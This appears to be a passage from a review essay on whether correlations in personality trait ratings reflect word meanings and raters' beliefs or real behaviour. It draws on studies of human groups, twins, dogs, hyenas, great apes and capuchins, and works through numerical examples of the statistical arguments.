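For *Retrospective estimates of act frequencies* (1987), the German psychologists Peter Borkenau and Fritz Ostendorf repeated the comparison with real behaviour. They videotaped eight groups of six men discussing controversial topics. Five judges watched each whole discussion and then estimated how often each man had done each of 16 kinds of act. Four other judges coded every act as soon as they had seen it. Two assigned each act to exactly one category, and the other two rated how good an example it was of each of the 16.

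The correlations from the memory estimates were substantially closer to those from the full ratings than to those from the single labels. Borkenau and Ostendorf concluded that the evidence supported a "systematic overlap hypothesis". On this view, people judging from memory count one act towards several categories, as the meanings of the words allow, and earlier researchers had mistaken this for an error because they had counted each act only once.

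This is much better evidence than Romer and Revelle's. It came from the real behaviour of 48 men, and the judges who coded the acts were not the ones who estimated from memory, so one person's habits with words could not have shaped both tables. Memory is also a less likely explanation, since judges who rated each act on the spot produced a similar pattern. But all the judges spoke the same language and probably shared many beliefs. If they all thought that interrupting people was a bit like showing off, both tables would link the two, and we still wouldn't know whether the men who interrupted were the ones who showed off.

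A companion paper in German, *Untersuchungen zur faktoriellen Struktur retrospektiv geschätzter und on-line kodierter Verhaltensfrequenzen* (1987), compares the same three kinds of record on 48 men in eight groups, but uses factors instead of individual correlations. It measures factor congruence, which is high when the same items have large and small weights on the corresponding factors in two sets of data. By this measure the memory estimates were closest to the single-label codes, whereas the overlap hypothesis predicts that they would be closest to the full ratings.

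So the advantage of rating every category depends on how one compares the tables. This result counts somewhat against the idea of overlap, but it doesn't support Shweder and D'Andrade either. They had treated single labels as the accurate record that memory distorts. If the factors from memory resemble the factors from single labels, then the retrospective judges had noticed something about which men did what.

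### Accurate beliefs, or familiar words?

*Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987) also used the videotapes to test raters' beliefs about which acts go together. Judges estimated how likely a person who does one of the 16 things is to do another. Their answers closely matched the correlations among the memory estimates, as one would expect on any theory, but they also matched the correlations among the acts that other judges had coded as they happened. An implicit personality theory that matches the coded behaviour isn't obviously a source of distortion, since a rater who fills a gap in his memory with a true belief about people will usually fill it correctly.

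The judges did make one clear mistake. They had an accurate idea of how common each kind of act was, but they didn't make proper use of it when they estimated the chance that someone who did one thing would also do another. That chance depends partly on how common the second act is. If nearly everyone in a discussion agrees with somebody at some point, then nearly everyone who jokes a lot will too, whether or not joking has anything to do with agreeing. The mistake is rather like the errors that Shweder had described. This suggests that people are bad at estimating how often things occur together but can still tell which things go together more than others, which is all they need for the pattern of correlations in a set of ratings to be right.

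We can know that beliefs are accurate without knowing where they come from. In 1986 Seymour Epstein and Leslie Teraspulsky asked people how strongly pairs of behaviours were related, such as how neatly a student keeps a desk and how thoroughly the same student takes notes in class. The answers agreed well with correlations that other researchers had observed, and Epstein and Teraspulsky credited people with some skill as intuitive psychologists. Semin and Krahé suspected that people had only consulted the meanings of the sentences. They gave the same 21 pairs to 60 British students and asked how similar each pair was in meaning. The table shows how well the average answers in each study correlated with the observed relationships.

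| Kind of behaviour | Estimates of relatedness | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .96 | .86 |
| Friendliness | .82 | .68 |
| Extraversion | .57 | .61 |

Judging the sentences worked nearly as well as judging the people. In a second study, Semin and Krahé told one group of students that the behaviours came from 5 days of observation and another that they came from 30. If the students were thinking about how people behave over time, the 30-day group should have been more accurate, but its judgements matched Epstein and Teraspulsky's data slightly less well.

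Borkenau disagreed, and pointed to the link between school grades and intelligence. Presumably he meant that people expect the two to go together although "good grades" and "intelligent" don't mean the same thing. Krahé and Semin, in *In search of explanations*, replied that similarity in meaning was still the simpler and more adequate explanation. For a case like grades it looks like the worse explanation, unless "similar in meaning" includes everything people associate with a word. An earlier study suggests that it often does. Michael Gara and Seymour Rosenberg found in 1981 that judgements of similarity in meaning depend both on the features that two trait words share and on how often people think the traits occur together. So the column of meanings in the three-table method partly reflected beliefs about which traits occur together, and Block and his colleagues had been right to ask what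 it measured.

The right-hand column of the table counts against the systematic distortion hypothesis, whoever was right about what goes on in people's heads. Shweder had predicted that the correlations among real behaviours would not resemble the similarities in meaning, but here they resemble them quite closely. However, there were only seven pairs of each kind, and Epstein and Teraspulsky had picked them to range from no relationship (−.01) to a strong one (.73). Pairs that differ that much are easier to put in the right order. An ordinary questionnaire contains far more pairs in the middle of that range, where a rater who relied on meaning might go wrong much more often.

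### Verbs and adjectives

Semin and Greenslade accepted that the meanings of words shape some ratings, but thought the effect depends on the kind of word. Their example is a shopper who puts a tin of caviar in a bag, pockets something else, jokes with the cashier and walks out. An observer can record each of these acts without deciding what sort of person the shopper is. Calling the shopper dishonest is an interpretation, and it would not hold if the shopper owned the supermarket. Verbs such as "take" and "joke" refer directly to what happened. Adjectives such as "honest" get much of their meaning from their relations to other adjectives, so ratings that use them should follow those relations.

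In their experiment, 225 students at the University of Mannheim each imagined a typical introvert, a typical extravert or an unspecified person in one situation, which was a pub, a seminar, an ice hockey match, a demonstration or everyday life. The students judged how often the person would do ten things, such as joke, smoke and disagree, and how well six adjectives, such as "reserved" and "lively", described the person. Thirty other students rated how similar the words were in meaning.

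For each of the 15 combinations of person and situation, Semin and Greenslade compared the correlations between items with the items' similarities in meaning. The two sets of figures had an average correlation of .83 for adjectives and .24 for verbs, so meaning accounted for 69% of the variation in the adjective correlations and 6% in the verb correlations. Verb ratings also varied more with the situation. Students gave an unspecified person an average of 6.4 out of 7 for getting excited at an ice hockey match and 3.7 in a seminar, whereas situations had no reliable overall effect on the adjective ratings.

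The correlations of .83 and .24 reflect differences between the students, not between people they had observed, because the 15 students in each combination all judged the same imaginary person. A student who pictured a livelier introvert than another did would probably also give a higher number for "talkative", and this alone would produce a correlation that follows the meanings. The adjectives also included near-opposites such as "reserved" and "talkative", which make a strong match easier to get. The experiment can't show that ratings with verbs are accurate, because there was no real behaviour to compare them with. For that, Semin and Greenslade relied on their study from the year before, in which people recalled a real episode using only verbs. Those judgements correlated highly with how the behaviours had occurred together and hardly at all with similarity in meaning.

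D'Andrade's videotape study had given the opposite result with words for concrete acts. One reason may be that its words weren't equally concrete. Semin and Fiedler (1988) later replaced the division into verbs and adjectives with four kinds of term, illustrated by "A is talking to B", "A is helping B", "A likes B" and "B is an extraverted person". Anyone can see that A is talking, but it takes interpretation to decide that A is helping. Several of the categories for the family, such as "praise" and "comply", are more like "helping" than "talking", so their meanings could have affected the ratings more.

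If Semin and Greenslade are right, Shweder and D'Andrade were wrong to blame a general weakness of human memory. Personality psychologists would still have a problem, because the ratings behind the Big Five mostly use adjectives, and Semin and Greenslade found that meaning matters most for adjectives.

### Ratings and the people rated

Other critics argued that trait ratings contain information that word meanings could not supply. In 1986, Gerald Mendelsohn and Weiss, who had written the 1979 critique with Block and Thorne, published a paper whose title referred to the "implausibility" of the semantic explanation.

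The behaviour geneticist David Rowe had already tested the hypothesis in 1982, using questionnaires that identical twins filled in about themselves. Researchers ordinarily correlate a person's answer to one item with the same person's answer to another, but Rowe correlated one twin's answer to the first item with the other twin's answer to the second. If "talkative" and "sociable" go together only because each person wants to give consistent answers, the correlation should vanish when the answers come from two people. Rowe found that the pattern of correlations across twins resembled the ordinary pattern within individuals, and took this as support for the reality of the traits.

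His method excludes some explanations, such as one twin's habit of agreeing with every statement, which can't raise the other twin's scores. But it doesn't exclude shared meaning. In the imaginary office from the beginning, "punctual" and "reliable" both depended on how late people were, with paths of .9 and .4, while arriving on time and returning borrowed things were unrelated. Suppose that identical twins' lateness correlates at .5. One twin's score for "punctual" will then correlate with the other twin's score for "reliable" at .9 × .5 × .4 = .18, even though the two habits are unrelated. This happens because lateness runs in the family and both twins use the words in the same way.

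Rowe's twin data are therefore good evidence that people's answers depend on what they are like, but weaker evidence that the traits are organised as the answers suggest. The other replies leave the same gap. The research on overlapping acts explains why related words should get related scores, but it doesn't show whether people who do one thing also do another. In 1992 Borkenau returned to the subject with a review of implicit personality theory and the five-factor model (the Big Five). By then few of his colleagues still doubted that ratings carry some information about the person rated.

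In 1988, Douglas Kenrick and David Funder wrote in *Profiting From Controversy*, a review of the long argument over whether traits exist, that trait ratings must reflect the people rated as well as the raters' theories about people if they are to be useful. A natural way to check is to see whether raters agree. A shared theory that talkative people are sociable can make each rater's scores for the two traits correlate, but it can't by itself make two counsellors agree that one particular boy is more talkative than another. For that, they must have noticed something about the boys. But two counsellors who both know which boys talk most, and who both assume that talkative boys are sociable, will also agree about which boys are sociable, even if neither has observed how sociable the boys are.

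## Tests in animals against recorded behaviour and ratings by strangers, 1997–2008

Two zoo keepers who both assume that playful chimpanzees are friendly can agree on which ones are friendly without checking, just as two counsellors can with boys. Psychologists can also ask a person about himself, and he may know things that no counsellor has seen. Chimpanzees can't answer questionnaires, so all ratings of them come from people, who use human words to describe them.

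### Human words for animals

Psychologists have some reason to trust trait words for describing people, because speakers of a language have always had to describe one another and have probably coined words for the differences that matter most. Uher and Asendorpf (2008) point out in *Personality assessment in the Great Apes* that this reasoning doesn't apply to animals that most speakers never meet. People didn't coin "sociable" to describe orangutans, for example, which rarely form groups in the wild. Experts can draw up a list of words for a species, but they may pick the traits that humans notice most easily, or those that fit their own beliefs about human personality.

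The number of factors found in ratings of chimpanzees depends on the questionnaire as well as on the chimpanzees. When researchers rated chimpanzees on a list of adjectives that experts had first drawn up for rhesus monkeys, they found three factors. A list based on a human Big Five questionnaire, which researchers had used on chimpanzees since 1997, repeatedly gave six. This difference doesn't show that any rater distorted anything, because a questionnaire with no questions about curiosity can't produce a curiosity factor, however well the raters know the animals.

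In *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas (Crocuta crocuta)*, a study of 34 captive hyenas, Gosling (1998) took the precaution of having experts define 44 trait words in terms of hyena behaviour and merge words that seemed too alike, such as "fearful" and "apprehensive". Even so, one of the five factors in the ratings consisted of "warm", "affiliative", "sociable" and, at the opposite end, "cold". Gosling showed that the hyenas' rank, sex, age and appearance could not explain the five factors, but this does not settle whether four words so closely related in meaning went together because of anything hyenas do.

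Animals make the question easier in one respect, because they don't know the words people use to describe them. A dog that people call friendly can't try to match its behaviour to the word. A man who thinks of himself as outgoing may make a point of both talking and going to parties, because he believes that outgoing people do both. The meaning of the word would then have shaped his behaviour, and even a perfect record of it would show the two habits going together.

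### What records and strangers can show

Researchers who study animals use both ratings and coded behaviour. *Rating vs. Coding in Animal Personality Research* (2010) points out that coding also relies on human scorers. A scorer has to decide, for example, whether a shove was play or aggression.

*From mice to men* (Gosling, 2001) reviewed the field and concluded that ratings of animals were generally reliable and showed some validity. Agreement between observers averaged .52, about as high as in studies of people. *Are we barking up the right tree?* (Gosling and Vazire, 2002) judged the field by Kenrick and Funder's criteria, drawn from the debate over human traits. It found strong agreement between observers and evidence that ratings predict both behaviour and real-world outcomes, and concluded that the ratings "do not merely reflect the implicit theories of observers projected onto animals".

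Even when ratings predict what each dog does, the raters' beliefs may account for much of the pattern of correlations between traits. The usual way of testing ratings against behaviour is poorly suited to finding out whether they do.

Suppose that raters score each dog on "energetic" and "affectionate", while coders record how much each dog runs and how often it greets people. If "energetic" predicts running and "affectionate" predicts greeting, the raters know something about individual dogs. Even when the two ratings correlate at .6, running and greeting are certain to correlate only if each rating predicts its behaviour almost perfectly.

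The limit is easy to calculate, because a correlation can be treated as the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 1 is then an angle of 0°, and a correlation of 0 is a right angle. Say that each rating correlates at .9 with its own behaviour, which is an angle of about 26°. The correlation of .6 between the ratings is an angle of about 53°. The lowest possible correlation between running and greeting is the cosine of all three angles added together:

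*lowest possible correlation = cos(26° + 53° + 26°) = cos 105° ≈ −.26*

So even with ratings this accurate, the dogs that run most could be slightly less likely than others to greet people. The two behaviours would be certain to correlate positively only if each rating correlated with its behaviour at about .95 or higher. These are worst-case figures. In practice behaviours will often go together when the ratings do, but the only way to find out is to correlate the behaviours with each other.

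If strangers who have seen only a photograph of each dog give it much the same scores as its owner does, the owner may have been going by the dog's looks. If the strangers are wrong about individual dogs but their ratings still show the same correlations between traits, then beliefs about dogs, or the meanings of the words, are enough to produce those correlations. Passini and Norman's students similarly produced the usual five factors after 15 minutes in a room together.

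As with the students, the strangers' success wouldn't prove that ratings by people who know the subjects got their structure in the same way. It would be more informative if the strangers failed to reproduce the structure of the owners' ratings, because the owners would then probably have learned that structure from their dogs.

### Dogs and their owners

In 2003 Gosling, Virginia Kwan and Oliver John tested ratings of dogs, using ratings of people as the standard. Seventy-eight owners rated themselves and their dogs. For each pair, a second person who knew them also rated both. The dog scales were adapted from a human Big Five questionnaire and covered energy, affection, emotional reactivity and intelligence.

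The researchers compared ratings of dogs with ratings of people on three criteria, and the ratings of dogs did as well on all three. One criterion was internal consistency, which is how closely the items on a scale correlate. High consistency, which psychologists normally regard as a good sign, is not evidence against the systematic distortion hypothesis, because raters may also answer items consistently when the items have similar meanings.

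Agreement between the two raters is better evidence. The table gives the average agreement across the scales, before and after the researchers statistically controlled for the other scales.

| Agreement between the two raters | Dogs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Each scale as it stood | .62 | .55 |
| With the other scales removed | .56 | .52 |

The second row is directly relevant to the worry about the two keepers. Suppose an owner and a friend have both noticed how energetic each dog is, and their energy ratings agree at .64. Neither has noticed how affectionate any dog is, but both believe that energetic dogs are affectionate, so each bases the affection rating on the energy rating, with a standardized path of .8. Their affection ratings will then agree at .8 × .64 × .8 = .41, which looks like reasonable agreement. Holding both energy ratings constant reduces it to zero.

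In the real data the agreement fell only from .62 to .56, so the two raters must have had separate information about most of the traits. The drop was even smaller for ratings of people, and the same conclusion applies to them. This is probably the study's best evidence against the suspicion that raters notice one thing about an animal and guess the rest.

However, the result doesn't show that dogs high on one trait tend to be high on another. It also can't show whether the raters had separate evidence for each word within a scale. If "energetic" and "active" belong to the same scale, removing the other three scales doesn't separate them.

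The higher figure for dogs doesn't show that dogs are easier to judge than people. In the ratings of people, one of the two raters was the person being rated, who could draw on thoughts and feelings the friend couldn't see, whereas both of a dog's raters could only observe it from the outside. The dog's owner and the friend may also have talked about the dog. A friend who has often heard an owner apologise for her nervous dog is likely to rate it as nervous too.

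To address this second problem, Gosling, Kwan and John compared the earlier ratings with observations made at a dog park by strangers, who didn't know the dogs and had not heard the owners' stories. On this criterion, too, people had judged the dogs as accurately as they had judged the humans. An owner's belief that her dog is nervous can't make a stranger at the park see a nervous dog, so these results are further evidence that the ratings contained information about the animals. But the study compared each rating with observations of the same trait, so the calculation with the three angles still applies.

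### Looks and projection

The researchers also had strangers rate the dogs from photographs. An owner and a friend might agree that a terrier is energetic only because everybody expects terriers to be energetic, and a stranger could make the same guess from a photograph. For looks to explain all of the .62 agreement between owners and friends, each group's ratings would have to correlate at about .79 (the square root of .62) with an impression based on looks alone, which is a lot to expect of people who know the dog.

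Kwan, Gosling and John (2008), in *Anthropomorphism as a special case of social perception*, found that stereotypes based on appearance influence how people see dogs. Such stereotypes could also create correlations between traits. If people think that small dogs are both nervous and clever, their ratings of the two traits will correlate across a mixture of small and large dogs, even if small dogs are neither. But breeds that look different often behave differently, so judgements based on appearance aren't always wrong.

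The same research dealt with a more familiar objection, that owners see themselves in their pets. An anxious owner might rate her dog as anxious because she assumes that it feels as she does. Kwan and colleagues compared how strongly people project their views of themselves, and their views of others, onto dogs and onto other people. Neither kind of projection was stronger for dogs than for humans. Kwan goes further in the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Beastly Selves*, writing that projection seems to be a bigger problem when people judge other people.

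This is a good reply to anyone who trusts ratings of people but not of animals, but a weaker one to D'Andrade and Shweder, who distrusted both. If the structure of human ratings comes largely from the meanings of words, ratings of dogs could be as good as ratings of humans and still have the same fault.

Projection of this kind is unlikely to explain much of the structure of ratings. Suppose that owners' ratings of themselves as energetic and as affectionate correlate at .5, and that each self-rating affects the matching rating of the dog with a path coefficient of .3. Projection then adds only .3 × .5 × .3 = .045 to the correlation between the dog's two ratings. It would add more if the correlation between self-ratings and their effects on the dogs' ratings were all much stronger. But an owner can hold a theory that energetic dogs are affectionate without projecting anything about herself.

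### Chimpanzees and other apes

Primate researchers had meanwhile compared ratings with records of behaviour. In 2005, Pederson, King and Landau used the list of adjectives that gives six factors in chimpanzees, adding a description of behaviour to each so that raters would know what it meant for a chimpanzee. They then tested whether the animals' factor scores were related to a larger number of single behaviours. Uher and Asendorpf describe the associations in this and two similar primate studies as low to moderate.

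Even low correlations are evidence that the raters had noticed something, if more of them are statistically significant than chance would produce. But the comparison involves many correlations. Six factors and 20 behaviours, for example, would give 120, and about six of those would pass the usual 5% significance test even if the ratings contained no information.

Factor scores also make it harder to learn whether behaviours go together. Suppose that playing and grooming are uncorrelated among chimpanzees, but that raters think of both as signs of sociability. A sociability score that gives them equal weight will correlate at .71 with each. A researcher who saw these two high correlations might well conclude that a single disposition underlies both behaviours, when the correlations arise only because the score includes both.

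Uher and Asendorpf designed their own study to avoid human trait words for as long as possible. They began with biologists' descriptions of what great apes do and combined the behaviours with the situations where they occur. They treated approaching an unfamiliar object, for instance, as a possible sign of curiosity, and attacking it as a possible sign of aggressiveness. The resulting 19 traits included food orientation and sexual activity, which human personality questionnaires barely cover.

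They then studied 20 apes at Leipzig Zoo, five each of bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. In one of 14 tests, a masked experimenter silently offered food in gloved hands, and in another, the ape found a strange object in its cage. Observers coded more than 120 hours of video and watched the apes for a further 240 hours. Ten keepers, who with a few exceptions did not attend the tests, rated the apes on 17 of the traits. Each trait had one item with an adjective, for example that the ape is very curious, and usually two with only verbs, for example that it often touches new objects at great length.

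| Compared, trait by trait | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Measured behaviour and adjective ratings | .35 |
| Measured behaviour and behaviour-worded ratings | .56 |
| Adjective ratings and behaviour-worded ratings | .71 |

The keepers' ratings matched the apes' recorded behaviour considerably better when the items described behaviours than when they used trait adjectives. For friendliness towards other apes, the behaviour-worded ratings correlated at .63 with the records and the adjective rating at −.06. Wording mattered much less for dominance, where the correlations were .73 and .61.

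Semin and Greenslade's distinction between verbs and adjectives would lead one to expect this result, and Uher and Asendorpf could check it against real behaviour, which was not possible in the experiment with imaginary introverts. But their comparison gave the verbs an advantage, because they had written the verb items to describe some of the behaviours they measured, and had usually given each trait two of these items but only one adjective. Two items are more reliable than one, other things being equal, and an item about touching new objects ought to predict how long an ape touches a new object.

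The modest figure of .35 can't be blamed on poor records, as critics had blamed the low correlations in Shweder and D'Andrade's seven studies. The researchers repeated everything after a few weeks, and the apes' scores for behaviour were very stable. The average reliability over the two periods was .87 for the behaviour scores and .94 for the adjective ratings. Correcting for the remaining error hardly changes the result:

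*corrected correlation = .35 ÷ √(.87 × .94) ≈ .39*

A better explanation is that the adjectives covered things the tests did not, or that the keepers understood them differently from the researchers. The results for arousability, meaning how easily an ape gets excited, hint at this. The keepers' adjective ratings correlated at .42 with signs of excitement in strange situations, but at only .07 with excitement before feeding. With so few apes, the correlation of .42 could be due to chance. But if keepers do use such words in a special sense, people who judge the words' similarity without knowing any apes may have different meanings in mind from the keepers.

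The two kinds of rating agreed with each other better than either agreed with the records. Shweder and D'Andrade might have taken that as another sign that raters rely on their own ideas. Another possible explanation is that the same keepers gave both ratings, based on the same years of experience, while the tests covered a few weeks.

The correlations may overstate how well the keepers knew individual apes, because the data pooled four species. If gorillas are less playful than bonobos, a keeper who knew only an ape's species could still predict some of its behaviour. But the study also found evidence that the keepers had been watching. They agreed more about traits that the apes had more opportunity to show at the zoo, and for the adjectives, agreement and opportunity correlated at .63. Keepers who relied only on a shared stereotype or on gossip would have had no reason to agree less about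 traits that the apes seldom showed. Newcomb's counsellors, by contrast, had agreed almost as well about behaviour that hardly any of them had seen.

None of these figures shows how traits correlate with one another. If ratings of two traits correlate at .6, and each rating correlates with the matching behaviour at .56, the average for the behaviour-worded items, the correlation between the two behaviours could be anything from −.97 to 1. Uher and Asendorpf could have correlated their behaviour scores with one another, but with 20 apes, chance alone typically moves a correlation of zero up or down by about .23. They left the question of which traits group together to later research.

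### Strangers and structure

There appears to be no published study from these years in which people rated animals they had never met on a long list of traits, and researchers compared the factors from those ratings with the factors from ratings by people who knew the animals. The photographs of dogs could help to show whether an owner's scores came from the dog's looks, but not whether strangers and owners connect the traits in the same way.

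Research on pigs came fairly close to such a test. In 2000 Françoise Wemelsfelder and colleagues found clear agreement in how observers who didn't know the pigs described their behaviour. But these observers had watched the pigs, so their agreement may have come from what the pigs were doing. Nobody tested whether the descriptions predicted anything else.

The hyenas would have been good subjects for the missing study. Strangers who had seen only photographs could have rated them on the same 44 words as the observers, who had known the animals for an average of 6.3 years. The strangers would almost certainly have put "warm", "affiliative" and "sociable" together, with "cold" at the other end, because the meanings of these words are related. It is much harder to predict whether their ratings would have linked "vigilant" with "vocal" and "moody", as the observers' ratings did in Gosling's study.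 These words are not close in meaning, so if only the observers had linked them, the observers had probably learned to do so from the hyenas.

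## Separating raters' beliefs from real differences among apes and monkeys, 2008–2017

If the factors in ratings of animals come from the meanings of words, the same list of words should give the same factors in every species. Researchers who study apes and monkeys could check this because many of them had been using versions of one questionnaire.

The psychologist James King made the first version of the questionnaire, for chimpanzees. Weiss (2017), in *Exploring Factor Space (and Other Adventures) with the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire*, describes how King took 41 adjectives from a list of terms for the human Big Five and added two, "clumsy" and "autistic", from descriptions of chimpanzees. King then explained each adjective in one to three sentences about chimpanzee behaviour. For example, a "fearful" chimpanzee reacts too strongly to real or imagined threats by screaming, grimacing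 or running away. These sentences leave raters less freedom to decide what a word means. But King kept them consistent with the dictionary, so words that overlap in ordinary English probably still overlap in the questionnaire.

*The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality* (King and Figueredo, 1997) reported six factors from ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on the questionnaire. Five resembled the human Big Five. The sixth and largest, dominance, combined adjectives that belong to several different factors in people. Weiss, King's former student, added five items for orang-utans and later another six, bringing the total to 54.

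### The same words for several species

In people, fearfulness goes with anxiety and other signs of low emotional stability. In King and Figueredo's chimpanzees, "fearful" went with low dominance. *Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny*, a draft manuscript, lists studies with the same result in several other kinds of ape and monkey, along with some exceptions. The word means much the same for a person as for a chimpanzee, so its meaning alone can't explain why it groups with different traits.

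In 2006, Weiss, King and a colleague found five factors in orang-utans, but no separate factor for Conscientiousness. The items that might have formed one combined with the Openness items in a factor the researchers called intellect.

Gosling's hyenas didn't fit the human pattern either, although many of the trait words came from research on people. Their five factors were Assertiveness, Excitability, Human-Directed Agreeableness, Sociability and Curiosity. "Friendly" and "sociable" are close in meaning, but "friendly" correlated at only .38 with the Sociability factor and at −.57 with Assertiveness. The observers called a hyena friendly mainly when it was unassertive.

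These differences are good evidence that raters don't just reproduce the meanings of words, but some of them may come from the questionnaires. Weiss and King suspected that theirs lacked suitable items for an animal as solitary as the orang-utan, and added three more for Conscientiousness. In 2017 Weiss still considered the question unresolved. In the hyena study, six of the 44 items described how the animals behaved towards people, and without them the study could hardly have found a factor for agreeableness towards humans. The choice of items can also affect which factors appear within one species. According to *Chimpanzees have five universal personality dimensions* (2013), a news report, another questionnaire gave five factors in chimpanzees and a possible sixth, and one of the five was a mixture called "reactivity/undependability".

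A more serious objection is that raters may have a different implicit personality theory for each species. Anyone who works with chimpanzees knows that they compete for rank. A keeper might therefore assume that a fearful chimpanzee is submissive, but not assume the same of an orang-utan. Ratings of the two species would then produce different factors even if the keeper had never noticed whether fear and submission go together in either.

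This would require keepers to share fairly detailed theories. Believing that chimpanzees are more aggressive than orang-utans isn't enough, because a belief about the average ape doesn't link one trait to another. Weiss (2017), in *A Human Model for Primate Personality*, reports that ratings of chimpanzees in zoos, a sanctuary and a research centre produced similar factors, and that the raters' culture made little difference. This is evidence against folk beliefs as the explanation, but weaker evidence against professional ones, since keepers in different countries may have learned about chimpanzees from the same books.

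King, Weiss and Farmer compared 74 zoo chimpanzees with 43 at a sanctuary in the Republic of the Congo. Four factors appeared in both groups, but Neuroticism and Openness did not clearly appear at the sanctuary. Weiss attributes this to the small number of items for these factors, three for Neuroticism and two for Openness.

Bonobos' personality factors differ considerably between zoos and the wild. A single stereotype shared by all raters should have produced the same factors in both places. However, field researchers and zoo keepers may have different stereotypes, so the difference doesn't rule out stereotypes as the source of the factors. Researchers could test this by asking both groups which traits go together in bonobos in general, without having them rate any individual. If their answers differed in the same way as their ratings, beliefs would be a plausible explanation.

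### Splitting a rating into parts

In *All too human*, Weiss, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues (2012) used statistics to try to tell whether curious orang-utans really are playful or raters only believe that they should be. The study had 230 raters, according to a news report, *New research suggests apes have human-like personalities* (2012).

The method treats each rating as a sum:

*rating = overall average + item + animal + rater + (animal × item) + (rater × item) + remainder*

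The first parts reflect that some items and some animals get higher scores than others, and that some raters give higher scores. The "animal × item" part is how much higher or lower an animal scores on a particular item than its other scores would suggest. The "rater × item" part is the same for raters, as when a keeper gives every ape an unusually high score for curiosity. The remainder includes one rater's particular opinion of one animal.

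Suppose Paula and Peter each rate two orang-utans, Ada and Ben, from 1 to 7. The first number in each cell is for "curious" and the second for "playful".

| | Original ratings | Rater effects removed | Animal effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paula on Ada | 7, 6 | 6, 5.5 | 5, 4 |
| Paula on Ben | 3, 2 | 2, 1.5 | 5, 4 |
| Peter on Ada | 5, 5 | 6, 5.5 | 3, 3 |
| Peter on Ben | 1, 1 | 2, 1.5 | 3, 3 |

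The average of all eight ratings is 3.75. Paula's 7 for Ada's curiosity is this average, plus 0.25 because "curious" gets higher scores than "playful", plus 2 because Ada gets higher scores than Ben, plus 0.75 because Paula gives higher scores than Peter, plus 0.25 because Paula is especially generous about curiosity. The other parts happen to be zero.

Weiss and colleagues' first analysis removed both the differences between raters' averages and the rater × item part. In the example, this takes 0.75 and 0.25 off Paula's 7, leaving 6. Doing the same for every rating makes Paula and Peter agree completely and leaves only the differences between Ada and Ben. After adjusting the real ratings this way, the researchers found the same factors as in earlier studies.

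Their second analysis instead removed the animal × item part and the differences between animals' averages. Ada and Ben now have identical scores, and the only remaining differences are between Paula and Peter. In the real data, this analysis produced a different set of factors from the published ones. Weiss and colleagues reasoned that the published factors should have appeared here if they had come from the raters.

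As a third check, Weiss and colleagues ran a multilevel factor analysis, which separates two kinds of correlation. One kind comes from how each rater's scores vary from ape to ape, and the other from how raters' average scores differ. They drew factors only from the first kind and placed no constraints on the second. The factors again resembled the published ones. They concluded that apes' personalities resemble ours because we are related to them, not because raters rate apes as if they were human.

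### A belief that both raters share

Suppose that timed observations show Ada and Ben playing equally often. Paula and Peter had both noticed that Ada was more curious, and both believed that curious orang-utans are playful, so they rated her as more playful too. Their belief is false of these two apes, but the first analysis doesn't correct for it. With the rater effects removed, Ada still scores 4 points higher than Ben on both items, and the correlation between "curious" and "playful" is perfect.

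The subtraction removes only what differs between the raters. Here they share a belief, so its effect remains and appears as a difference between Ada and Ben. The multilevel analysis has the same weakness, because Paula's playfulness scores vary from ape to ape in line with her belief.

The first analysis can't fully remove the effect of a belief even when only one rater holds it. If Peter had watched the apes play and given both a 3 for playfulness, Paula's scores for the two traits would still correlate after the subtraction. The correlation across the four pairs of scores would fall from 1 to .71. The subtraction does remove cruder kinds of projection. If Paula thinks that all orang-utans are curious and playful, like children, and Peter thinks that none are, their ratings of the two traits will correlate for a reason unrelated to differences between the apes.

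The second analysis is more useful, because raters usually disagree about individual animals. If Paula thinks Ada is more curious than Peter does, and both believe that curious apes are playful, Paula will also give Ada a higher score for playfulness. Their disagreements would then have the same structure as the belief. Weiss and colleagues found different factors in the disagreements, which is some evidence against a shared belief.

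The strength of this test depends on why the raters disagreed. The last column of the table contains only Paula's habit of giving higher numbers, not the belief that produced the correlation between the two traits. Habits like this remained in the data for the real second analysis, and could have produced different factors even if a shared belief also affected the ratings. A better test would have been to remove both the raters' habits and the animals' averages, and then look for factors in what remained.

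The hyena ratings suggest that raters' disagreements can follow the meanings of words. Gosling's four observers hardly agreed about which hyenas were curious. The reliability of their average score was .05, which means only about 5% of its variation came from differences the observers agreed on. If the rest were random error, we would expect the score to correlate with anything else at no more than √.05, or about .22. Yet "curious" correlated at .61 with the Curiosity factor, which also included "exploratory", whose reliability was only .19.

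Some of this may be chance, because there were only 34 hyenas and each item contributes to its own factor. But it looks as if an observer who thought a hyena was exploratory usually also thought it was curious, even though observers disagreed about which hyenas had these traits. Weiss keeps items with low agreement as long as it is above zero, partly because random error is unlikely to form a meaningful factor. That is true of random error, but observers who disagree about the animals could still produce a factor if they agree about which words go together.

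### What capuchins did and how people rated them

Statistics on ratings alone can't reveal a belief that all the raters share, so researchers also need a record of what the animals did. In Leipzig, Uher and Asendorpf found that ratings of great apes matched recorded behaviour better when the items described behaviours than when they were adjectives. They doubted the usual practice of attaching definitions to human adjectives, because ratings of "friendly" were unrelated to how much an ape groomed others. A widely used list for primates defines "gentle" as responding to others in an easy, kind manner, and one would expect a gentle ape to groom others more. But nobody knows whether raters follow the definition or their own idea of the word.

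Uher and Visalberghi (2016), in *Observations versus assessments of personality*, repeated the comparison with capuchin monkeys. Forty-nine people at nine research institutions rated 150 capuchins on 20 traits, using 21 adjective items and 34 descriptions of behaviour. Behaviour was recorded only at the primate centre in Rome, so the correlations between ratings and behaviour come from only 15 to 26 monkeys, depending on the trait. The researchers took 146 measurements in 17 situations, and a monkey that took part in everything was recorded for about 31 hours.

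| Trait | Adjective and behaviour-worded ratings | Behaviour-worded ratings and recorded behaviour | Adjective ratings and recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness to other capuchins | .97 | .77 | .81 |
| Playfulness | .80 | .65 | .49 |
| Gregariousness | .31 | .25 | .72 |
| Competitiveness | .90 | −.03 | .01 |
| Vigilance | .72 | −.12 | −.06 |
| Average of all 20 traits | .73 | .38 | .39 |

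Descriptions of behaviour no longer had an advantage over adjectives. For gregariousness the adjective did much better, even though one of the behaviour items was simply that the monkey sits close to others in its group. The theory that ratings go wrong mainly because adjectives are abstract does not easily explain this.

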